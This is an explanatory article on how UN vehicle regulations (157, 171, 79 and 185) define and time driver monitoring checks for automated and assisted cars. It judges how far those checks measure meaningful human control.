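# Driver monitoring requirements as real-time measures of human control

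## What driver monitoring is meant to show

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software in a car to estimate the driver's state from the eyes, head, hands or use of the controls. It matters most in cars that steer and brake for their drivers. These drivers have less to do than ordinary drivers, but the car still depends on them in some situations, and nobody from the manufacturer or the licensing authority is on board to check whether they are ready. Regulators have therefore defined readiness by signs that the car can measure while moving.

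UN Regulation 157 sets driver monitoring requirements for cars that take over the driving on motorways and call the human back when necessary. UN Regulation 171 sets them for cars that assist a driver who remains in charge throughout. Both govern type approval, the official certification a vehicle model needs before a manufacturer may sell it. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, takes driver monitoring into account in its ratings but cannot stop a car from being sold.

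All three rely on signs that a sensor can detect: a closed eye, a turned head, a hand on the wheel, an occupied seat, a fastened belt. But the public wants the driver to be able to step in and prevent a crash. How well these signs indicate that ability depends first on what the car leaves the driver to do.

### Supervisors and fallbacks

The common scale of driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and SAE International, an association of engineers. The industry calls the document J3016, its number at SAE. The scale sorts systems by how much of the "dynamic driving task" they perform. This task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the surroundings and reacting to them, and does not include choosing a destination.

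At Level 0 the human does all of this work. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, a Level 2 system does both, and in each case a driver must do the rest. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole task, though at Levels 3 and 4 only under limited conditions. A Level 3 system may still need a human when something fails or when those conditions no longer hold, whereas a Level 4 system must handle both situations without one. SAE International published a new edition of the *Taxonomy* in September 2026; earlier regulations and studies use the older definitions.

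Assisted driving is Level 2. The UN calls such a system a Driver Control Assistance System (DCAS). UNECE (2024), the UN commission under which governments agree vehicle regulations, treats it as performing only part of the driving, so the driver must do the rest and supervise. Conditionally automated driving is Level 3. This level includes the Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), which Regulation 157 governs. It also includes an example from ISO/SAE, a traffic-jam feature that does all the driving in dense motorway traffic and needs a human again once the traffic clears. The car's request that the human take back the driving is called a transition demand.

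A plain-language chart by SAE International (2021) summarizes the driver's job at each level. The Level 2 entry reads "You must constantly supervise these support features", and the Level 3 entry reads "When the feature requests, you must drive". Supervising the system at Level 2 calls for a different state of mind from serving as its fallback at Level 3.

SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an earlier edition of the standard, distinguishes monitoring from supervising, which also includes responding as needed. A supervisor watches both the road and the system, and looks for trouble without waiting for an alert. The 2018 text counts drivers of ordinary cars as monitoring even when they glance away to tune a radio, as long as they sample the scene often enough to drive competently. A requirement that treated every glance away as a failure would therefore hold supervisors to a stricter standard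 than ordinary drivers.

A fallback has to be receptive but does not have to monitor at all. SAE International defines receptivity as the ability to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. The standard compares this to noticing a fire alarm when it rings, without having watched it. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing a request to intervene. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary of automated mobility, adds that the fallback must be qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and receptive to evident failures as well as to requests. If a tie rod in the steering breaks and the car lurches to the left, the person in the driver's seat should feel it and act, whether or not the car issues a request.

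The SAE scheme does not guarantee that a Level 3 car can bring itself to safety if the human fails to respond to a demand to take over. Regulation 157 is stricter and requires the car to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it stops by itself. An unanswered demand in an ALKS therefore leaves the car stationary, perhaps in a live motorway lane. This is better than a car that nobody is driving, but it is still a hazard.

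Both roles describe what the human is supposed to do. According to ISO/SAE, a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. A car's stated automation level is therefore no evidence of what the person in the seat is doing. Monitoring is meant to provide that evidence. SAE International defines monitoring the user as assessing whether, and to what degree, the user performs the specified role. It expects monitoring to be useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, where it can counter misuse and the over-reliance that comes with complacency. Monitoring is less useful at other levels because experience with Level 1 had shown no significant misuse, and above Level 3 the car can reach safety without a human.

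Researchers have questioned whether people can do either job well. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman writes that the key to safe assisted driving is that the supervisor can intervene effectively when necessary, which he calls "easier said than done". He adds that manufacturers can have an incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems, and that drivers confused by this may not see why they must keep watching. *Automated Vehicles*, by Calvert, Johnsen and George, asks whether it is reasonable to expect someone who has in effect become a passenger to take the wheel at any moment.

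### Present, available, attentive, aware, able

"Ready" can mean several things, and a check that establishes one of them may establish nothing about the others. Specialists already distinguish some of these meanings. *Technical study for General Safety Regulation, driver assistance monitoring systems DAMS*, a study for EU vehicle rules by the British transport laboratory TRL, lists driver presence and wakefulness as separate items for regulation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) sets out concepts for a driver's state and for a driver's performance. A sensor pointed at the driver can measure state much more easily than performance. Five things are worth distinguishing when judging a monitoring requirement.

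| The driver is | Meaning | Someone who falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Present | In the driver's seat, with the belt fastened | A driver who has climbed into the back |
| Available | Able to answer a transition demand | A driver who has fallen asleep |
| Attentive | Gaze or head directed to the road, the mirrors or the driving task | A driver who is reading a phone |
| Aware | Understands what the traffic is doing and what is likely to happen next | A driver who looks at a lane closure and does not take it in |
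| Able to act well | Can choose a fitting response and carry it out in time | A driver who sees the closure and swerves into an occupied lane |

Regulation 157 sets measurable criteria for whether a driver is "available" and "attentive". Both terms have narrower meanings there than in everyday speech, so a driver can be attentive under the regulation while thinking about something unrelated to driving.

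A motorway case shows how much can be missing when the first three are in place. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) describes a Level 3 car in congested traffic that comes upon emergency responders sending everyone off at the exit after a serious crash. The car issues a request to intervene. Suppose the driver has spent the past twenty minutes answering messages on the car's display, and at the request she looks up and takes the wheel. A monitoring system would pass her on every count, because she is in her seat with her belt on, is awake and responded promptly, and has her eyes on the road ahead.

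But she has not followed the traffic for the last twenty minutes. She takes the flashing lights for roadworks and expects the queue to carry on straight ahead. She does not know that a motorcyclist has been riding up between the lanes. When a police officer waves her towards the exit, she is slow to understand and turns across the next lane into the motorcyclist's path without looking over her shoulder. The camera has correctly recorded her as facing forwards the whole time.

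A driver can also be aware of a situation but unable to act well in it. For example, a driver responding to a transition demand may grasp the scene at once, including a nearby motorcyclist, but freeze and stop dead in front of a lorry. A supervisor in an assisted car can fail in similar ways without any transition demand. He may stare at a stationary lorry ahead and assume, until it is too late, that the car is about to brake for it.

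### Meaningful human control

The wider idea behind these requirements is that a human should remain in control of a dangerous machine. The most developed account of what that means comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out token control, such as that of a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

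Diplomats and engineers liked the phrase, but had no detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that human presence, or "being in the loop", is not sufficient for control. Someone can be present and able to influence part of a system, but lack the information or options to influence the part that matters. Even someone whose actions make a substantial difference may be psychologically unable to respond appropriately, or may have no accurate idea of what the machine can do. The driver in the motorway example closely fits this description.

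Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of human control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this theory from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for human control.

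Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the facts or the reasons were different in a way that mattered morally, the system would behave differently. The relevant people need not include the driver. For automated cars, the two philosophers want the system to follow all the traffic rules set by the public authority and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

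Tracing is the condition that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With machines, responsibility can be traced to designers, managers and regulators as well as users. At least one person among them must be in a position both to know what the system can do and to see that others may rightly blame them for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A carmaker and a driver can divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way, leaving nobody who meets the condition.

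*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that the term "meaningful human control" should specify the kind of control that avoids "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does.

People have disagreed from the start about whether control requires a human close to the action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought that careful planning by commanders could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures secure it. On their view, a car whose occupant is reading could in principle be under meaningful human control, exercised by its designers and the authorities that set its limits. A check on the driver would then cover only part of that control.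 The driver's part matters most when the car issues a transition demand, or throughout the journey if the car is only assisting. For this part, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say designers must find out whether drivers are "in practice able and motivated to do their part when requested".

### Proxies and preconditions

A proxy is a measurable sign of something that cannot be measured directly. Gaze direction is a proxy for attention, and a hand on the wheel is a proxy for involvement in the driving. Driver monitoring cannot avoid proxies, and they often work well, but a proxy can mislead if it matches the real thing only under the conditions in which it was tested. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the story of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It answered correctly because it relied on the background, which was snow in most of the wolf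 photographs, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

An assessor can ask two questions to test whether a driver monitoring system tracks attention. If the driver were attentive, would the system register it? If the driver were inattentive but everything else looked the same, would the system detect the difference? A camera that tracks the eyes may do well on the first question and badly on the second, since a daydreaming driver's eyes can point the same way as a careful driver's.

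A precondition is necessary for control but does not show that a person has control. For example, someone must be in the driver's seat to control the car from it, but a person sitting there may not be in control. Preconditions also vary with the person's role. A supervisor cannot supervise if they look away from the road for long stretches, whereas a fallback driver needs to look only when the car requests a takeover.

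The two definitions suggest that a readiness check measures something control needs, not control itself, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If the sensor is right that the driver is asleep, the driver is not in control. If it is right that the driver is awake and facing forwards, one obstacle to control is absent, but others may remain. A pass could still be very useful evidence if drivers who pass respond much better than drivers who fail, but only experiments can show whether they do.

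Anyone judging a monitoring requirement therefore has five questions to answer. Their order matters because a good answer to a later question is of little use if an earlier answer is poor.

1. What does the rule demand? An assessor needs the exact signs, time limits and consequences, since "the driver must be attentive" may come down to a head that points forwards.
2. Does the sensor detect it? Sunglasses, darkness, an unusual posture or a deliberate trick may separate what the system reports from what the driver is doing.
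3. Does passing predict a good response? This takes trials in which drivers who have passed must deal with a real or simulated hazard, and in which researchers score the quality of the response as well as its speed.
4. Does monitoring change behaviour? Warnings may bring a driver's attention back to the road, or they may only teach the driver how to keep the system quiet.
5. What follows for control and responsibility? If a driver passed every check and crashed all the same, someone has to decide whether that driver was ever in a position to prevent it, and who else was.

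## What UN Regulation 157 requires, second by second

The first version of the regulation, United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), came into force on 22 January 2021 and limited Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) to 60 km/h, which in practice meant dense traffic. The 01 series of amendments followed on 4 January 2023, raising the limit to 130 km/h and allowing automatic lane changes. The driver checks in that revision, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), still apply. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of changes on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes four later supplements and lists no change to the driver checks.

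A driver can activate the system only on a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. She must be in the driver's seat with her belt fastened, and the car must have classified her as available. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car normally has to issue a transition demand.

### Checks while the car is driving

Under the driver-presence rules in paragraph 6.1.2, the car must issue a transition demand if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second. It must also issue one as soon as the driver unbuckles the seat belt, although the usual seat-belt alarm may replace the sound of the demand.

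Under paragraph 6.1.3, the car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each shown her to be available within the last 30 seconds. Examples include input to a control that only the driver can use, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body, but a manufacturer may use other criteria.

The two signs need not occur at the same time. A driver who blinks and then shifts in her seat twenty seconds later has met two criteria within the 30-second window. If she then sits still for more than 30 seconds, blinking alone will not be enough for her to count as available. Requiring two signs protects against a single sign that persists by reflex or that the camera misreads. However, a drowsy driver who produces two accepted signs every 30 seconds can count as available for hours, unless the manufacturer has chosen stricter criteria.

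The car must also give a distinctive warning as soon as it can monitor fewer than two criteria, just as it would if the driver had stopped responding. This could happen if a car relies on blinking and head movement, and the driver's sunglasses hide her eyes. The warning continues until the car detects an appropriate action from her or issues a transition demand, which it must do after 15 seconds of warning at the latest. Treating a blocked sensor like an unresponsive driver is safer than assuming the driver is available.

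None of these checks requires the driver to look at the road. She can read a message on the car's display and still count as available, because she blinks and moves her head while reading. The regulation requires the car to suspend "other activities than driving" on its own displays as soon as it issues a transition demand, but the car cannot stop her from reading a book or, in most cases, using her own phone.

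National law may require more of the driver than the car can check. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes German law on Level 3 as allowing the driver to turn away and read emails on the display, but still requiring her to follow the driving well enough to notice system errors. The availability criteria cannot establish whether she is following it that well. In assisted driving, by contrast, the car has to check the driver's hands and gaze continuously, because she is supposed to supervise.

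### Taking back the wheel

Gaze and hands matter when the driver takes back control. Under paragraph 6.3.1.1, a driver is attentive if the car confirms at least one of the following: she is looking primarily at the road ahead, she is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or her head movement is directed primarily towards the driving task. A car can therefore rely on her head movement without establishing where her eyes are pointing.

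How much this matters depends on how she ends the automated driving. Paragraphs 6.2.4 and 6.2.5 provide several ways.

| What the driver does | Requirement for the hands | Role of attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the off switch | She must be in control of the steering, for instance because the switch is on the wheel or the car confirms her grip | No separate requirement |
| Steers against the system | She must be holding the wheel | Helps determine how hard and how long she must steer |
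| Overrides the system by braking or accelerating | She must be holding the wheel | No separate requirement |
| Takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand or minimum risk manoeuvre | She must have taken hold in response to it | The car must confirm that she is attentive |

The regulation makes attentiveness a strict condition only when the driver answers a request to take over by simply taking hold of the wheel. If she presses a switch on the wheel while looking at her phone, she can end the automated driving without passing a gaze check. The regulation does require protection against accidental presses, such as a double press or a minimum duration. One could defend the rule on the ground that this makes the press a deliberate act, though it doesn't show that she has seen the lorry ahead.

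When the driver steers against the system, the car must give way once her input exceeds a threshold of force and duration. That threshold must vary with factors that include her attentiveness. It makes sense to require a firmer or longer input from a driver who is looking away than from an attentive one steering around debris, since the distracted driver may have knocked the wheel while reaching for something. The regulation leaves the size of the difference to the manufacturer, who must explain it during the approval.

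The pedals cannot switch the system off unless the driver is holding the wheel. If her hands are off the wheel and she brakes harder than the system, the car slows down but keeps steering, and issues a transition demand. Switching on the indicator has the same effect. These rules prevent an absent-minded press of a pedal from leaving a car at motorway speed with nobody steering.

The car may also reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input has created an imminent risk of collision. This offers some protection when an attentive driver sees a lane closure and swerves into an occupied lane. The protection is optional, relies on the car's sensors rather than any check on the driver, and applies only to collisions the car detects in time.

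Once ALKS is off, the driver has the whole driving task. Regulation 157 forbids an automatic switch to any function that continuously steers or controls the speed, so assisted driving can start only if the driver chooses it. Corrective steering may fade out gradually to help the driver adjust, and emergency braking and stability control must remain on.

The driver who spent twenty minutes answering messages would meet all of these requirements, because these paragraphs set no minimum time for watching the traffic. In the terms used earlier, Regulation 157 tests whether she is present, available and attentive, but not whether she is aware or able to act well.

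### Who sets the criteria

Manufacturers define much of the test themselves, so it can differ between cars despite the numbers in the regulation. The manufacturer chooses which signs of driver availability to use and must justify their number, combination and time intervals with documented evidence. It must also declare how the car confirms that the driver is attentive, and it may replace the listed criteria with "equally safe" ones. A technical service, an organization that carries out approval tests for the authorities, then assesses the manufacturer's case.

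The meaning of words such as "primarily" depends on this process. The attentiveness paragraph does not specify the period or the proportion, so a gaze "primarily" on the road ahead could mean most of the last half-second or most of the last five seconds. It also does not state how safe the listed criteria are, which makes it difficult to judge whether a substitute is equally safe. Two approved cars could therefore classify the same driver differently while both comply with the regulation.

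This flexibility makes sense because fixing the exact camera measurements in 2021 would have tied every later car to that year's sensors, and different interiors need different solutions. But an outsider can learn little from the certificate alone about how demanding the checks are. Anyone assessing a particular car also needs the values the manufacturer declared and the evidence the technical service accepted.

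### From the last signs of availability to the stop

Suppose a driver loses consciousness at the wheel of an ALKS car on a clear motorway. The car detects two signs of availability just before this happens and none afterwards, and its manufacturer has set it to wait as long as the regulation allows before issuing a transition demand. The distances in the table assume a steady speed.

| Time since the last signs | What happens | Distance at 130 km/h | Distance at 60 km/h |
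|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car last detects two signs of availability | 0 km | 0 km |
| 30 s | The car must treat the driver as unavailable and start warning her | 1.1 km | 0.5 km |
| 45 s | The car must issue a transition demand | 1.6 km | 0.75 km |
| 49 s | The car must have escalated the demand, including a warning she can feel | 1.8 km | 0.8 km |
| 55 s | The minimum risk manoeuvre may begin | 2.0 km | 0.9 km |

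The last row gives the earliest moment for an action, while the other rows give the latest. If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, paragraph 5.4.4.1 requires the car to start the minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It sets no latest moment. The minimum is meant to give a driver who can respond a fair chance to do so before the car begins to stop, but it also delays the manoeuvre when the driver cannot respond.

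During the manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². At that rate, it needs another 9 seconds and about 160 metres to stop from 130 km/h, or 4 seconds and 35 metres from 60 km/h. The unconscious driver's car would therefore stop about a minute after her last signs of availability, or later if it brakes more gently.

Where the car stops depends partly on the system's approved speed. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that the car can reach a hard shoulder or another safer place where traffic permits. A slower system may stop the car in its own lane. In either case ALKS then switches off, the car must not drive away without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until she has restarted the car.

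The regulation also allows, and in some cases requires, a much faster response. The car may treat the driver as unavailable at any time, so a system that tracks eye closure need not wait 30 seconds after her eyes close. If she slides out of the seat, the car issues a transition demand just over a second later. The minimum risk manoeuvre can begin about 11 seconds after she leaves the seat, by which time a car at 130 km/h has travelled about 400 metres. After a severe failure of the car or of ALKS, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

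Events on the road can also shorten the sequence. Regulation 157 distinguishes planned events, such as reaching the driver's exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle or a load falling from a truck. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the transition demand as soon as it detects the problem. For a planned event, it must do so early enough to stop beforehand if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, a car that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4.0 m/s² must issue the demand at least 520 metres ahead.

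### Why two kilometres can be acceptable

If the driver were unconscious for two kilometres of assisted driving, the car would travel that distance without the supervision it depends on. The introduction to Regulation 171, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, permits only automated driving systems to let the driver disengage, on the grounds that only they can manage all the situations reasonably expected in the conditions for which they are designed.

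Regulation 157 is meant to make that true of ALKS. The active system must handle all situations, including failures, and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. To drive at 130 km/h, it must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead; braking from that speed at 5 m/s² takes about 130 metres. It must also keep driving throughout the transition demand. If it does all this, the unconscious driver is much like a passenger for those 55 seconds, because no one on the road is relying on her.

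The argument depends on how well the system drives, and the regulation acknowledges limits to that. Up to 60 km/h, ALKS must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses an unobstructed road in front of it under specified conditions. At higher speeds, it need only have strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. The regulation also acknowledges that the system may not fully provide the required protection in situations the regulation doesn't specify. If the system failed to avoid the pedestrian, a driver who was awake but absorbed in a film would be unlikely to do so either. The availability check exists so that someone can answer a transition demand, and it offers little protection against a hazard that develops in two seconds.

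British law makes the same distinction. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that a car counts as driving itself when it is in a mode in which nobody controls it or needs to monitor it. The agency, which approves vehicles in the United Kingdom, expects cars with a Regulation 157 approval that covers the country to meet this threshold. It still reviews each one before listing it as self-driving, and looks for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has validated the system on British roads. An approval from another country is not enough by itself for a car to be listed.

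### Cars with these systems

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have brought such systems to market, as Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot L3 respectively. Both light up the steering wheel in turquoise to show that the car is driving, which fits the regulation's requirement for an indication that the driver can perceive without looking straight at it. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Mercedes-Benz put the controls for Drive Pilot in the rim of the wheel, above where the thumbs rest. Placing the off switch on the wheel is one of the solutions that Regulation 157 suggests, because a driver who reaches for it there already has a hand on the wheel.

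It is unclear whether buyers can still order either system in late 2026. A valid approval would not show that they can, because an approval can remain valid after sales end. A manufacturer must notify the authority when it stops producing an approved type altogether, but under the regulation production has not finally ended while the manufacturer still intends to seek approvals for software updates to cars on the road. Cars already sold can keep using ALKS long after it is no longer offered to new buyers.

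### Regulation 185 and the fallback user

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for these rules, adopted UN Regulation 185, a much broader regulation on automated driving systems. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, including those with no human driver. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation gives states a common framework for issuing their own approvals and does not automatically approve driverless vehicles for public roads.

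When the forum voted for the new regulation, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would come into force in roughly a month. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted under the treaty unless more than one-fifth of them do. If adopted, it would take effect when the six months end, at the end of January 2027. For the rest of 2026, Regulation 157 remains the UN regulation in force for a driver who hands over the driving on a motorway.

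GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes an amendment to Regulation 157 that would exempt cars whose ALKS is already approved as a feature under the new regulation. Manufacturers could then use the new regulation without also having to satisfy Regulation 157. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent the proposal to the June vote, and UN News reports that the forum adopted amendments to roughly 90 existing regulations at that session. Supplement 5 was probably among them, but UN News does not list them. The amendment would not repeal Regulation 157 or cancel approvals under it.

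Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the draft of the new regulation relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on other evidence, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). That evidence comes from the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe), and monitoring of vehicles in use. Regulation 157 already gives manufacturers wide discretion over driver criteria. Under Regulation 185, even more will depend on how good the manufacturer's argument is and how well the authority can challenge it.

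In Regulation 185, the fallback user is the person who must be ready to take over. The regulation separates features that may rely on a fallback user, called ADSF-1, from features that may not, called ADSF-2. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes an SAE proposal to clarify in the guidance that a human on board does not lower the standard for stopping. A car in either class must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

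Before a user takes over, the car must determine that she is "suitably engaged". The conditions include touching the steering wheel and looking towards "the driving task relevant area". An earlier draft referred to "a" relevant area, and an amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) changed "a" to "the" in May 2026, shortly before the vote. The reason appears in an April proposal, summarized in the same source, for the guidance to treat the area as a set of zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. A user might have to look at one zone or several, depending on the feature and the situation.

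The zone proposal would be more demanding than Regulation 157 in some cases and less in others. A driver about to join a busy lane might have to check a mirror and a side window as well as the road ahead, whereas the older regulation accepts any one of its criteria. But a look at the speedometer could conceivably count on its own under the proposal, and Regulation 157 does not list the instruments among its gaze criteria. Much depends on guidance that is not yet final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

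Some governments already want stricter rules for the handover. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organization in Brussels, proposed changes to Regulation 185 and to its counterpart for countries outside the type-approval system. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes them. Under the central proposal, if the user is still not suitably engaged when the time for the transition runs out, the car would have to abandon the handover and bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", meaning a safe stop. If the user had started the handover herself, the car could instead go back to driving. It would have to tell her promptly that the handover had ended, and why.

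Another proposal concerns users who ask for control when they are not fit to drive. The user of an ADSF-2 feature need not be available during the journey and may have been asleep. The five sponsors fear that manufacturers could read the present wording as requiring the car to begin a handover whenever the user requests one. They want the car to begin only if it can determine that the user is available to drive.

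They would also change the meaning of "suitably engaged". Instead of having to touch the steering wheel, a user would have to be physically in a position to operate the controls, and her gaze could cover several relevant areas. She would also have to have "demonstrated an appropriate response to transition of control". This goes beyond the driver checks in Regulation 157 because it concerns the driver's performance as well as her state. Deciding what counts as appropriate is difficult. If a steady grip and a small steering correction were enough, the messaging driver would probably pass again.

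The sponsors also propose that the car keep itself under safe control until the handover is complete, gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the user takes over, and increase them again if it begins to respond unsafely. That would help with a driver who looks ready but isn't, because the car could react to how she drives during the first seconds. Under a further proposal, when a handover starts, the car would suspend the entertainment and other activities it provides, much as Regulation 157 already requires for its displays.

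These are only requests for change. The UN's expert group on automated driving put change requests on the agenda of its meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's timetable includes at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

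## What the rules for assisted driving require of hands and eyes

Unlike an ALKS, an assisted-driving system (DCAS) depends on its driver throughout the journey because it is "not designed to handle each and every situation" (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). If the system fails to detect a stationary lorry, it cannot warn the driver, who must therefore already be watching the road. The car must check continuously that she is.

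The introduction to the regulation adds that the better a system works, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less she will supervise it. A car that drifts out of its lane every ten minutes keeps its driver alert, but one that drifts twice a year does not, even though she must still correct it both times.

### The hands-on-wheel rule

UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, the older rule for cars that keep themselves in lane, requires the car to check only whether the driver is holding the wheel. Within 15 seconds of the driver letting go, the car must show a visual warning. Within 30 seconds, it must turn the warning symbol red and sound an alarm. Within another 30 seconds, the steering assistance must switch off, and the car must sound a different alarm for at least five seconds or until the driver takes hold again.

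A driver could therefore let go of the wheel for a minute, in which a car at 130 km/h travels more than two kilometres. After that, the rule required only that the assistance end, so if the driver had lost consciousness, nobody would be steering. Holding the wheel is also weak evidence that a driver is supervising the car, since she can hold it with one hand and scroll through a phone with the other. Holding it does keep her hand where she may need it, but only trials can show how much that helps.

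Regulation 171 covers systems that go beyond the limits of Regulation 79. A manufacturer can still have a steering function approved under Regulation 79, unless it declares the function to be part of a DCAS.

### Disengaged hands and disengaged eyes

Regulation 171 defines driver disengagement broadly, as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. The required measurements are much narrower. A driver is "motorically" disengaged when she has taken her hands off the wheel, and visually disengaged when her gaze or head points away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. According to the regulation's introduction, monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A driver who has her hands on the wheel and stares at a stationary lorry, assuming that the car will brake for it,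 therefore counts as engaged.

The visual check is still stricter than the one in Regulation 157, which accepts head movement alone. Under Regulation 171, the car must track the driver's gaze. It may use head posture only when it cannot determine gaze or when head posture lets it detect the lapse sooner. The manufacturer decides which areas are relevant and when, but may not include the dashboard or the instrument panel.

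To count as engaged again, the driver must look back at a relevant area for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 200 milliseconds, which is hardly enough time to take in a busy junction. If this were the only rule, the driver could read a phone in four-second bursts without ever triggering a request. The regulation therefore requires a strategy for repeated short glances away, such as a longer look back or an immediate warning, but leaves the details to the manufacturer.

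The system may become active only if the driver is in her seat with her belt fastened and the car can monitor her for disengagement. If the camera temporarily loses sight of her eyes and head, assistance may continue, but the system must not take the car out of its lane.

### From the first request to the stop

The car can issue three kinds of prompt. A hands-on request tells the driver to hold the wheel, and an eyes-on request tells her to look back at the road. A direct control alert tells her to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately and without assistance.

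The table gives the latest times the 2024 text allows for a driver who never responds. The limits on the first requests apply above 10 km/h. A manufacturer may warn earlier or skip stages.

| Stage | Eyes away from the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if her eyes stay on the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Direct control alert | 13 s | No separate limit |
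| The car begins to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

If a driver collapses and her head drops towards her lap, the car must begin its stop within 18 seconds, or about 650 metres at 130 km/h. An ALKS car may take 55 seconds because it can drive itself in the meantime. At 130 km/h, a car travels 180 metres in the five seconds before the first request. The sequence of requests can end a long lapse but cannot help a driver who looks down when a lorry is 100 metres ahead.

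The Risk Mitigation Function, as UNECE calls it, carries out the stop. If the system can propose or start lane changes, this function must also be able to change lanes on a motorway, towards a slower or emergency lane where possible and safe. The car may not begin any assisted manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about disengagement.

The penalty for repeated lapses is lighter than in Regulation 157, where a single minimum risk manoeuvre locks the system until the driver restarts the car. Regulation 171 does not require the manufacturer to disable the system for the rest of the journey until prolonged disengagement has triggered more than one such response. A driver could therefore ignore every prompt until the car began to stop itself, then switch the assistance back on.

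### What the hands-off amendments changed

The 2024 text left two paragraphs blank for later rules on hands-off driving. The 01 series of amendments supplied such rules and became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the series allows systems that start manoeuvres themselves and systems that omit hands-on requests, and its first supplement only adds guidance on how approval authorities share information about incidents.

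Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says hands-off systems can already be approved for use on motorways. There, the driver of an approved car can keep her hands in her lap as long as the camera detects that her eyes are on the road. The car then relies on gaze alone as a sign of supervision, rather than on both gaze and hands, so an error in measuring gaze matters more.

An assessor can tell which rules apply from the first two digits of the approval number, which give the series of amendments. The times above apply to a car approved under 00. For a car approved under 01, the assessor also needs to know where the car does not issue hands-on requests and what limits that series sets on the driver's gaze.

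In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft 02 series. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it would let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest, because the extensions might bring DCAS too close to automated driving. This objection is serious because a car that steers, overtakes and leaves the driver's hands free feels much like one that needs no supervision, and only the prompts remind the driver to supervise it.

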